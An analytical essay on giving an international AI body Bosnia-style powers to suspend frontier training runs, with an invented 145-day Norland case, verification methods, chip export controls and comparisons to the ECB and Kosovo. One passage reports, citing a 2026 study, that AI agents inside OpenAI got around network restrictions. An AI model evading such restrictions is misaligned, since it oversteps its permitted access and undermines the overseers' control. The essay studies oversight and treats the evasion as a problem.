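One compromise would let the director's order take effect at once, without the board's approval, and stand unless a majority of the board, excluding the country hosting the run, votes to lift it. If the United States and China were the only members, China alone would decide whether to lift an order on an American run, so the board would need more members.

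The treaty should also specify what happens to a suspension when the director leaves. When the Steering Board appointed Crishock, it declared he would ensure legal certainty for all his predecessors' decisions, according to Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026). An AI body would need the same continuity, or a vacancy would make the suspended run lawful again.

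### An invented case: Norland's 145-day run

Norland is an invented country that has joined the treaty and made the director's orders binding in its law. Its regulator licenses a developer to train a model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. The length of the run follows from two short calculations:

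- 100,000 chips × 4×10¹⁴ = 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 5×10²⁶ ÷ 4×10¹⁹ = 1.25×10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which the cluster passes in about four minutes. The cluster passes the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

Sixteen of these chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² and five years to reach 10²⁴. (Scher and colleagues give one week for the first figure because they assume the chips work at full speed.) An inspector would have years to find a training run on sixteen chips before it crossed the upper limit, but would have to catch Norland's developer the same day.

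Norland notifies the international body on the day training starts. Ten days later the body's staff notice that the developer is using an undeclared training method, and the director asks for an explanation. Norland takes the five days that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. Its answer does not satisfy the director, and inspectors arrive the next day. They take a checkpoint and spend two weeks testing it. On day 30 the results show that the model has one of the dangerous capabilities listed in the treaty, and the director suspends the licence for thirty days.

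Norland's regulator refuses to recognise the suspension and tells the developer to continue. The director gives the regulator five days to withdraw the licence, the same time Bosnia's parliament had after Bonn. The regulator refuses again and appeals. A panel hears both sides and rules for the director after three weeks. On day 60, the last day of the suspension, the director voids the licence.

| Day | Step | Days left if training continues | FLOP completed |
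|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Norland notifies the body and training starts | 145 | 0 |
| 10 | The director asks about the undeclared method | 135 | 0.35×10²⁶ |
| 16 | Inspectors arrive and take a checkpoint | 129 | 0.55×10²⁶ |
| 30 | The director suspends the licence | 115 | 1.04×10²⁶ |
| 31 | The regulator refuses to recognise the suspension | 114 | 1.07×10²⁶ |
| 36 | The regulator lets the deadline pass and appeals | 109 | 1.24×10²⁶ |
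| 57 | The panel rules for the director | 88 | 1.97×10²⁶ |
| 60 | The director voids the licence | 85 | 2.07×10²⁶ |

If the developer obeys the suspension on day 30, the run stays 115 days from completion however long the legal dispute lasts. If it keeps training, as the regulator allows, about two-fifths of the run will be done when the final order arrives, even if every official meets very short deadlines.

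The final order also comes too late to prevent a model from existing. The copy saved on day 60 took about 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than twice as much as some of the models with which Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026. The developer could start using that copy, or send it to another country and finish the training there. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them because controls on the use of a finished model would be more invasive. A final order would have to cover every saved copy as well as the licence.

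The director was also rather lucky to have evidence by day 30. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents inside OpenAI got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A similar delay in Norland would push the suspension to about day 90, with 55 days left.

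The Steering Board's search for a High Representative shows how long governments can take to agree. Suppose Norland's developer had started training on 4 June 2026, when the board first failed to agree, according to Xinhua. The run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP on 3 July. The board failed again on 14 July, 40 days into the run, Oslobođenje reported. Training would have finished on 27 October, but on 2 December, 181 days after the run started, Crishock was still only acting High Representative, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026).

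The comparison is a little unfair to the board, because Crishock could use the office's powers in the meantime and there was no emergency. Governments might move faster over a dangerous training run, but they would also have far more money and national pride at stake.

### Approval before the run

Most of Norland's trouble comes from arguing while the chips are running. If the developer needed the international body's approval before it started, the same sixty days of questions, inspections and appeals would use up none of the 145. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that regulators already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments in advance. It also notes that companies plan frontier runs carefully beforehand, so a review could happen while the developer was still preparing.

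The drawback is that inspectors would have only a plan to judge. They could check the training method, the data and the security of the building, but they couldn't run the test that alarmed the director on day 30 until there was a model to test. A treaty could address this by requiring approval in stages. Norland's developer would get permission for the first 10²⁶ FLOP, stop on day 29 while inspectors tested a checkpoint, and continue only if they approved the next stage.

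Suitable chips could enforce the stages through the offline licensing that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes. If each of Norland's 100,000 chips were licensed for 10²¹ operations, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ in total and would stop automatically after 29 days unless the authority renewed the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a shutdown command, but blocking messages would not keep the chip running after its licence expired.

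### What happens when the overseers are split

A chip that needs its licence renewed to keep running stops by default. The treaty also needs a default for when its overseers disagree, as they eventually will. If runs continue by default, a government that wants one to continue only has to keep the others arguing for 145 days. If runs stop by default, any overseer who can prevent agreement can block one.

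Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the procedure before a rocket launch, in which every station is asked in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The rule suits a control room because everyone there wants the rocket to fly, but the overseers of AI would include rivals. The United States and China would each gain if the other's companies lost two months, so each would be tempted to find safety problems in the other's training runs.

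A treaty could discourage such objections by requiring the objecting government to choose a ground from the agreed list and publish its evidence, and by letting the objection lapse unless the appeal panel upheld it within a few weeks. It could also limit how many objections each government could raise. Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country, and a similar cap would force governments to save their objections for runs that really worried them.

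Some stops need no agreement when they happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices reach a level fixed in advance. In Norland's case, the run could stop automatically if it exceeded its declared size by 5 per cent or if inspectors lost access to the data. The board would argue about those conditions beforehand, when no company had billions of dollars at stake. But somebody would still have to judge whether a model's behaviour in a test is alarming.

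For a run as large as Norland's, "stop" is the better default, both before training and at the end of each stage, because a mistaken "go" can leave behind a model that nobody can recall. A mistaken "stop" delays the developer and costs it money, but a treaty can limit these losses and compensate the developer for them.

Whichever default the treaty adopts, somebody should test it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". An AI body could rehearse by halting a small run for an hour, with the developer's agreement, to find out whether the order reached the right engineers and whether they knew what to do.

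### Appeals and expiry dates

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100 chips, Norland's cluster would have cost roughly $3 billion. If the chips stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million. The 27 days between the suspension and the panel's ruling would cost the developer just under $60 million. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips to run its existing models for customers, though inspectors would have to check that it was not secretly training a model.

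A large AI company can survive that, but it might not survive an open-ended suspension. So both the developer and the host government should be able to appeal, and the panel should have a deadline. The panel would have to examine whether the overseer was justified in stepping in, which Bosnia's Constitutional Court would not do. That means examining whether the test results supported the suspension. If the panel found that they did not, it should be able to restore the licence and award compensation.

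The panel may miss its deadline. If the suspension then lapses, a panel member who sympathises with Norland has a reason to stall. A member who sympathises with the director has a reason to stall if the suspension instead continues indefinitely. The treaty could extend the suspension once, for a fixed period, and replace the panel if it still had not ruled by the end of that period.

A final order should have an expiry date too. A training run that is reckless today may be routine in three years, once researchers know how to control the resulting model. The order could last for a year, and the director would have to justify any renewal with new evidence. The developer could also reapply at any time with a better safety case.

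### Removing people

Of the Bonn Powers, the power to dismiss officials transfers least well to AI. The Bonn conference treated even repeated, intentional absence from Bosnia's Presidency as "lasting incapacity" to do the job. An AI treaty could still adapt the Bonn grounds for dismissal to cover a regulator who licensed training runs without reading the files, or a company officer who lied to inspectors about a hidden computing cluster.

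The order would bar the person from the post and make their later signatures invalid. A minister would have to enforce it against a regulator, and a company's board would have to enforce it against an executive. The ban should end after a fixed number of years or on a successful appeal, not whenever a later director chose to lift it.

If the director removed Norland's chief regulator on day 31, the run would continue, because the licence is already validly signed and the chips do not need daily reauthorisation. They would complete another 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP every day while the government looked for a replacement. The government wants the run to continue, so it would probably appoint somebody who agreed.

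Removing the head of the company would achieve little more, because the successor would answer to the same shareholders and inherit the same contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments run for years. A new chief executive with bills that large would have strong reasons to finish the run, whatever they privately thought of it.

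Removals worked better in Bosnia when the obstacle was a particular person's refusal, as with municipal officials who would not return stolen houses. Their successors also knew that they had been removed for refusing.

Dismissal might still be a fair punishment for deceiving inspectors. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every important decision about a frontier system, and a record made beforehand of who objected and what they said. These measures would at least show whom to blame. They also want to protect people who refuse, as Toyota does with a cord on its assembly lines that any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment. A treaty could give engineers the same right over a training run. Some employees of Norland's developer knew about the undeclared method before any inspector did, and with that right one of them could have stopped the run on the first day.

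## Where does the enforcement analogy fail?

Norland had joined the treaty and made the director's orders binding in its own law before the dispute began. The United States and China, where most frontier training takes place, have done neither, and outsiders could not make them. Malaysia or Brazil would find it much harder to ignore an outside decision, because they import the chips needed for training. The comparison with Bosnia can therefore hold in some countries but not others, even for identical training runs.

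Six differences between Bosnia and a country with frontier AI seem to matter most. Two of them rule out anything like the Bonn Powers over the United States and China unless both agree. A third, the difficulty of finding a hidden training run, could eventually make an AI body ineffective everywhere.

### Soldiers and vetoes

Bosnia was a small post-war country with foreign troops in it, and those troops helped Petritsch take over a bank in 2001. No government would send soldiers into a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia against the will of a nuclear power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow air strikes, but a strike on American or Chinese territory could start a war as bad as the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent.

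An AI body would also lack the kind of Security Council backing that the High Representative got in 1998. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so either could block one that ordered it to obey the director of an AI body.

Force may matter less than this suggests. Even in Bosnia, foreign soldiers seldom enforced a decision. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty, though neither could coerce the other. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article on what AI inspectors can learn from arms control, borrows methods from those treaties but says the same motives probably don't exist. Some of the treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI has less reason to settle for equality.

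A country that fears losing the AI race has more reason to defy an international body than Bosnia's politicians had to defy the High Representative. The United States and China are also so much stronger than Bosnia was that such a body could not force them to stop a training run, though it might still persuade them. The difference in strength is much smaller for most other countries, and chip suppliers could do some of the enforcement there that soldiers did in Bosnia.

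### Overseers who would also be subjects

None of the leading states on the Steering Board ever had to obey the High Representative. The United States could support removing a Bosnian politician without worrying that the High Representative might remove an American one. The most powerful members of an AI body would have to worry about being overruled themselves, because the training runs most worth stopping would often be theirs.

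In February 2026 the leader of the American delegation told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House transcript). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most countries at the UN as wanting to cooperate on AI and the United States as alone in pushing back. The American delegation was sceptical even of voluntary compacts. By June a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms" but still opposed global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

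*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) predicted that governments would create several overlapping institutions for AI, with none in authority over the others, because competition between major powers and between leading companies would work against anything more ambitious. One of those institutions might have some power over states, but a government that disliked its decisions could take the matter to a friendlier one. Bosnian politicians could not do this when the High Representative imposed a law.

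In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced this in an interview, where he also said American AI companies had to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments can evidently accept limits on how they use AI while still racing to train it, and under these agreements each still judges its own conduct.

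The AI race provides a better argument for self-binding. The United States would gain from submitting to an AI body if China did the same, whereas a Steering Board state would have gained nothing by submitting to the High Representative. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so an American president who wanted a longer pause would need China's cooperation.

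That motive could produce a treaty, but hardly a power like the High Representative's, which outsiders expanded two years after the parties signed a vaguer agreement. An override would therefore not work against the United States or China unless they had explicitly accepted it, and even then either could withdraw the first time the director ruled against it.

### Exporters in place of clerks

High Representatives depended on Bosnian courts, banks and clerks to carry out their decisions. They mostly complied in the Federation but often refused in Republika Srpska. An AI body might avoid some of these refusals by working through the companies that sell and operate chips.

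The United States already tries to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for this purpose in November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council helped write the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

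According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also covers a later change of customer, even if the data centre originally bought its chips for a permitted purpose.

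Exporters and data-centre operators have to apply the rule, and an operator that ignores it may get no more American chips. A bank clerk in Banja Luka who ignored Schmidt's order on party funding risked much less.

Enforcement through companies can still require help from local officials, and the enforcing government can itself be slow to act. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singapore's authorities. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President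 Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

An AI body could still work in countries that depend on foreign suppliers, even if the people told to carry out its decisions were unwilling, and it might do better there than the High Representative. But in the United States or China, a developer's engineers would have to choose between an outside authority and the government that can punish them. Like the clerks in Republika Srpska, they would probably obey the government.

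### Undoing what has happened

Bosnia's parliament could in principle amend or repeal any law that a High Representative imposed, but nobody can undo a trained model in the same way, because its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, are a computer file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

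The United States, which has more influence than any other government over the world's AI chips, has dropped its specific export control on the weights of models trained with them. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for certain model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system aimed mainly at chips. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

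Whoever copies a model still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a two-terabyte model would take 25 of them, more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. But engineers can often store weights less precisely, and at half a byte per weight instead of two, seven chips would be enough. Chip controls can limit how many copies run at once, and so how many customers or AI agents they serve, but they cannot reliably prevent a small group from running one copy.

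Bosnia's overrides were also less reversible than they look on paper. Inzko lifted the ban on Dragan Kalinić five years after Ashdown dismissed him, but could not restore the lost years. A developer whose run the director wrongly stopped would at least keep its checkpoint and could resume. This difference makes early intervention easier to justify than late intervention. It does not defeat the comparison, but it does deprive an AI body of an option that High Representatives often used, which was to wait for years while the domestic process failed and then repair the result.

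### Finding a run that nobody announced

Republika Srpska's assembly voted in public to stop its gazette from printing the High Representative's decisions. When a government defies an international body by passing a law, the defiance is almost always visible, because officials and judges must know about the law to apply it. But a government can defy an AI body secretly by training models in an unmarked building.

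Verification research is most encouraging about chips that inspectors already know about. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that inspectors could check compliance with rules on data-centre training within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

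Engineers are still designing that hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that rival governments could later compare it with what the developer had declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip as evidence of what it is doing. The recordings come from an Nvidia H200 and include training hidden inside a workload declared as ordinary use of a finished model. That is the right kind of cheating to test, but a test on one H200 doesn't show that the method would work on a cluster with 100,000 chips.

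Monitoring equipment can also reveal too much. According to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman cited in War on the Rocks, arms control is so rare because the openness that lets one state check another's promises may also expose secrets. A device that records the traffic in a competitor's cluster might capture its training methods, which are worth billions of dollars.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. If each were about as fast as an H100, these million chips would fill ten clusters the size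 of Norland's. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch has located house only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

Satellites are good at spotting big sites because of the sites' cooling equipment. In one sample of satellite images, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The table gives the paper's description of each size of site and how long it would take to reach two training thresholds at the speed assumed for Norland's chips.

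| H100-class chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |

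A site with 1,000 chips could therefore look like a hospital and still reach, within a year, the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if their operators actively conceal them.

Hiding a frontier cluster well would be difficult, though. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling would be manageable on the seabed but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, and technicians cannot easily replace a faulty cable under water. A hidden cluster would more likely be underground or disguised as a factory.

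A developer could also divide a run among several data centres that each look harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this makes it hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips from monitoring. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would probably be discovered. The network might need tens of thousands of locations, and technicians would have to visit them, so many people would know enough to report it. This argument is persuasive where whistleblowers can reach an inspector safely, but much less so where they would go to prison.

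Inspectors can check every declared site thoroughly and learn nothing about a secret one, but they have other ways to look for hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building plans for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and asking suppliers of specialised equipment who their customers are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising methods for checking limits on research and treats covert projects as a separate problem from the use of declared chips.

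Poor visibility makes enforcement much harder, but not impossible, for the largest training runs of 2026. These runs use enormous clusters, and new chips come from a handful of factories where inspectors could count them. But if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. An AI body could then overrule only governments that honestly reported their runs.

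### Aid, membership and chips

Outside states rewarded cooperation in Bosnia with reconstruction money and later with the prospect of EU membership. An AI body's members could offer chips and access to advanced models. Scher and colleagues suggest giving participating countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and imposing sanctions on those that need more pressure.

Chips should in some ways be a better inducement than EU membership, which Bosnia's politicians have pursued for two decades without getting it. A government can get chips within months. Because a new generation comes out every 12 to 18 months, it also has to keep buying them, and a supplier can attach conditions to each order.

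A country that is rewarded with chips for complying also gets the means to break the rules. EU membership would not have helped Dodik defy the High Representative in the same way. Online access to finished models would be a safer reward, because the provider can cut it off immediately and the customer never holds the weights.

At present the United States offers its technology on quite different terms. Kratsios used the New Delhi speech to promote an export programme supported by several American lending agencies and a new World Bank fund. He said of the data centres that American companies would build for partner countries, "They build it; it's yours." He was competing for customers, and a seller trying to win a market will be reluctant to require buyers to accept inspectors. The inducements are strong enough that this difference is not fatal, but the governments that control them would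 have to use them for safety.

### Which countries could an AI body overrule?

The comparison works best in countries that host large data centres but import the chips, because a data centre there may need an American licence even if its own government has approved it. Under the November rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Worldwide, data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have ninety days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

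The Malaysian permission remains valid and the operator would be breaking only American law, so this is not strictly an override. It still has much in common with the Bonn Powers. An outside authority makes the decision without the local government's consent, and local companies carry it out because they depend on the outsider. The rule also raises legal doubts, as the Bonn Powers have. Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

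If chip-supplying states agreed to follow an AI body's decisions when granting export licences, the body would gain real power over countries that import chips. It would have less power over training runs already under way, because blocking new sales does not shut down chips that are already installed.

Allies with their own AI developers, such as France, Japan and South Korea, are a harder case. Most of them also rely on American-designed chips, but some control supplies that the Americans need, whereas Bosnia never had anything that the Steering Board's members could not do without. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how few companies the chip supply chain depends on. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the process that joins them to their memory. The memory comes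 from three companies, two of them South Korean.

These governments can therefore bargain. ABC News reports that some US senators want a law to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that Washington cannot count on them to follow its lead. If a country like France had ratified the treaty, its courts would probably enforce a decision against a French training run. If it had not, the dispute would look more like Lajčák's negotiations over voting rules than Westendorp's citizenship law, and France would have more bargaining power than Republika Srpska did.

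The comparison is weakest for the United States and China. American export controls are the most determined attempt so far to limit one country's AI by denying it chips, and they have not stopped China from training advanced models. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they have ordered few because China is building its own supply (AsiaOne). He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind in models. If both are roughly right, a country can lag far behind in chips and stay close in AI, partly by renting computing power abroad and using its older chips well.

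Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off American companies because an AI body objected to a training run, since both rely on American military protection. This limits the pressure other countries can put on the United States, even though it depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The High Representative had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since he could do little that the outside states would not support, but an AI body would need those states to support action against themselves.

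### Is it fair to overrule only the weak?

An AI body that could stop a training run in Malaysia but not in California would invite the complaint, familiar in Bosnia, that powerful countries impose an authority they would never accept at home. Xinhua reported that Republika Srpska's leaders criticized Schmidt's changes to the election rules. Resentment of foreign rule made defiance easier to defend to voters there.

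American chip policy already provokes this complaint, and the Trump administration has made it too. Kratsios criticised Biden's Diffusion Rule for placing partner countries such as India in "a supposed second tier". Nine months later, the administration imposed special licensing on five countries but exempted American companies operating there. A Malaysian company may now need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one, as long as the exporter files a report.

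The complaint would be stronger for AI than it was for Bosnia in one respect. The High Representative oversaw the country where the war had been. An AI body with power over Malaysia alone would police a country that had done little to create the danger, while the companies that had done the most to create it continued their work. Klein and Patrick pointed out that policymakers from the Global South, who tend to care more about AI's benefits for development, had little part in the main international initiatives. Those policymakers would have good reason to see such a body as a way to preserve other countries' lead in AI.

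Defenders can reply that partial control is better than none. Risk depends on how many developers train dangerous models and how soon, so a body that stops some of them reduces the risk even if it can't stop others.

Whether this reply works depends on which countries the body leaves out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would likely catch up in a couple of years. Power over the remaining countries would then be extremely valuable, because it could make the pause much longer and would stop American and Chinese companies from moving their forbidden training runs abroad. But if the two leading countries kept training, stopping everyone else would barely delay the most capable models.

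Partial control is therefore worth having mainly after the strongest states have limited themselves, which is also when it would be easiest to defend as fair. Until then, governments might reasonably want control over the importing countries because it could stop some smugglers and reckless operators from doing harm, but they should not describe it as control over frontier AI. A treaty signed by both leading powers would not settle the question of fairness if it reserved a privilege for them, as MIRI's draft does with its vetoes, because countries such as Malaysia and Brazil could fairly ask why they had no veto.

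## Do other bodies that overrule governments offer a better model?

Other international bodies have held powers like the High Representative's on different terms. The European Central Bank (ECB) can withdraw a bank's licence in any country that uses the euro. Kosovo's International Civilian Office could annul laws and dismiss officials, but it closed in 2012 without doing either. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have let the United Nations punish even a great power for running a dangerous atomic project without a licence, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

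### Licences from the European Central Bank

The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, and since 2014 it has also supervised their banks. Under Article 4 of the regulation that gives it this supervisory role, only the ECB can grant or withdraw a banking licence in these countries. This applies even to small banks, whose everyday supervision the regulation mostly leaves to national authorities.

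A new bank still applies to its national authority, which can refuse a licence on its own. To grant one, the authority must send a draft decision to the ECB, which normally has ten working days to object.

An AI body could usefully copy this rule. Norland's regulator had issued the developer's licence itself, so it could tell the developer to ignore the director and keep training. If only the international body could issue licences, the regulator would have no licence of its own to defend. But the rule depends on national courts applying the body's decisions against their own government, as courts in EU countries generally do with EU law.

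The ECB may withdraw a bank's licence on its own initiative after consulting the national authority, or at that authority's request. Article 14 lets the authority object if closing the bank would threaten financial stability or disrupt plans to wind it down. The ECB must then wait for a period they agree on, but can end the wait if it finds that the authority has not taken the necessary steps. Article 16 lets the ECB remove bank managers who do not meet the legal requirements for their jobs. These powers are much narrower than the High Representative's, since the ECB cannot dismiss a finance minister or rewrite a country's banking law.

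In November 2019 the ECB withdrew the licence of AAB Bank in Austria over serious weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. The bank sued in the EU's General Court and lost in June 2022. The judges saw no manifest error in the ECB's finding that the bank had broken Austrian law for several years, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms withdrawal of AAB Bank’s authorisation*. PNB Banka in Latvia lost its licence on 18 February 2020, one day after the ECB's decision, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *PNB Banka AS împotriva Băncii Centrale Europene* (2025).

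The power can evidently take effect fast. But the Austrian and Latvian supervisors had both asked the ECB to act, so neither case shows whether a government would obey if it wanted to save the bank.

A bank has several chances to contest the withdrawal of its licence. The ECB must normally hear the bank before deciding, but in an emergency it can issue a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards. The bank then has a month to request a review by five outside experts, who must give an opinion within two months. The ECB must consider the opinion but may repeat its original decision. The bank can also sue in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. Baltic International Bank made such an appeal in 2025, according to MLex's *Baltic International Bank appeals EU court ruling on ECB license withdrawal* (2025).

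The review can complicate the lawsuit. In the dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Nemea Bank v ECB and Others* (2025), the General Court held that it no longer needed to rule on the challenge to the ECB's first decision because the ECB had replaced it.

A bank that asks for a review stays without its licence in the meantime, unless the ECB's Governing Council suspends the withdrawal. Delay therefore mostly hurts the bank, and AAB Bank waited 31 months for its first judgment. Under the same rule, an AI training run would stay paused during an appeal.

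National authorities comply partly because they help make the decisions. Each country's authority has a seat and a vote on the Supervisory Board, which drafts the ECB's decisions by simple majority. EU law also obliges the authorities to follow the ECB's instructions. If the ECB needs a national judge's permission to inspect a bank, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. Governments had a reason to accept all this in 2012, during the euro crisis. They wanted the euro area's rescue fund to be able to put money directly into failing banks.

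EU countries outside the euro can join voluntarily on much looser terms. A country must first pass a law requiring its authority to carry out the ECB's requests. But if it disagrees with a draft decision and the ECB insists, it can leave at once without being bound by the decision. It must then wait three years to rejoin.

The United States and China would probably ask for a similar exit from an AI treaty. The exit is tolerable in banking because a country that leaves must still regulate its banks under EU law. With such an exit, an AI body would lose its power over a government just when that government most wanted to finish a training run.

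### Kosovo's supervisors go home

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. Its government had accepted a plan by Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, which promised the Serb minority local self-government and protection for its religious sites. The plan also provided for a period of foreign supervision, which the International Civilian Office carried out with about 250 staff at its peak.

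The international office that supervised Kosovo could dismiss officials and block laws that threatened the Serb minority, but it never used either power, according to JURIST's *Kosovo parliament eliminates foreign supervisory committee* (2012). Pieter Feith, the Dutch diplomat who ran the office, explained in *« L’indépendance conditionnelle » du Kosovo*, an essay for the European think tank ECFR, that he had deliberately avoided the Bosnian practice of dismissing politicians and annulling laws. He wanted Kosovo's politicians to answer to their own parliament, constitutional court and civil society.

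A former member of Feith's staff argued in Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Kosovo* that the office had never really supervised Kosovo and that foreign powers would continue to supervise it after the office closed. The threat of an annulment may have discouraged some bad laws. But Kosovo's leaders also needed foreign troops, money and diplomatic recognition, so they might have behaved the same way even if Feith had had no powers.

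Karadaku's *Kosovo Preparing For End Of Supervised Independence* reports that in January 2012 the steering group overseeing the office announced it would prepare to close the office by the end of the year. The group's 25 members later judged the Ahtisaari plan "substantially implemented", according to The Independent's *Thirteen years after the end of the war international supervision of Kosovo*. In September parliament voted 98 to 10 to remove the office from the constitution, and the office closed on the 10th.

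The OHR missed its own planned closure in 2007. One difference is that Kosovo's government was willing to carry out the plan to get its supervisors to leave, while Republika Srpska's leaders want the OHR closed but resist the law on state property. Kosovo's steering group also had no member like Russia that rejected the whole arrangement, and its standard of "substantially implemented" was easier to meet than the full compliance Bosnia has to show.

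The outside states also lost little influence when the office closed. Szpala (2012), in *Kosovo (almost) independent*, pointed out that the NATO force and the EU's mission of police and judges were staying, and that Kosovo still depended on foreign aid. Feith had never annulled a law or dismissed anyone, so he left no disputed annulments or dismissals for a successor to defend.

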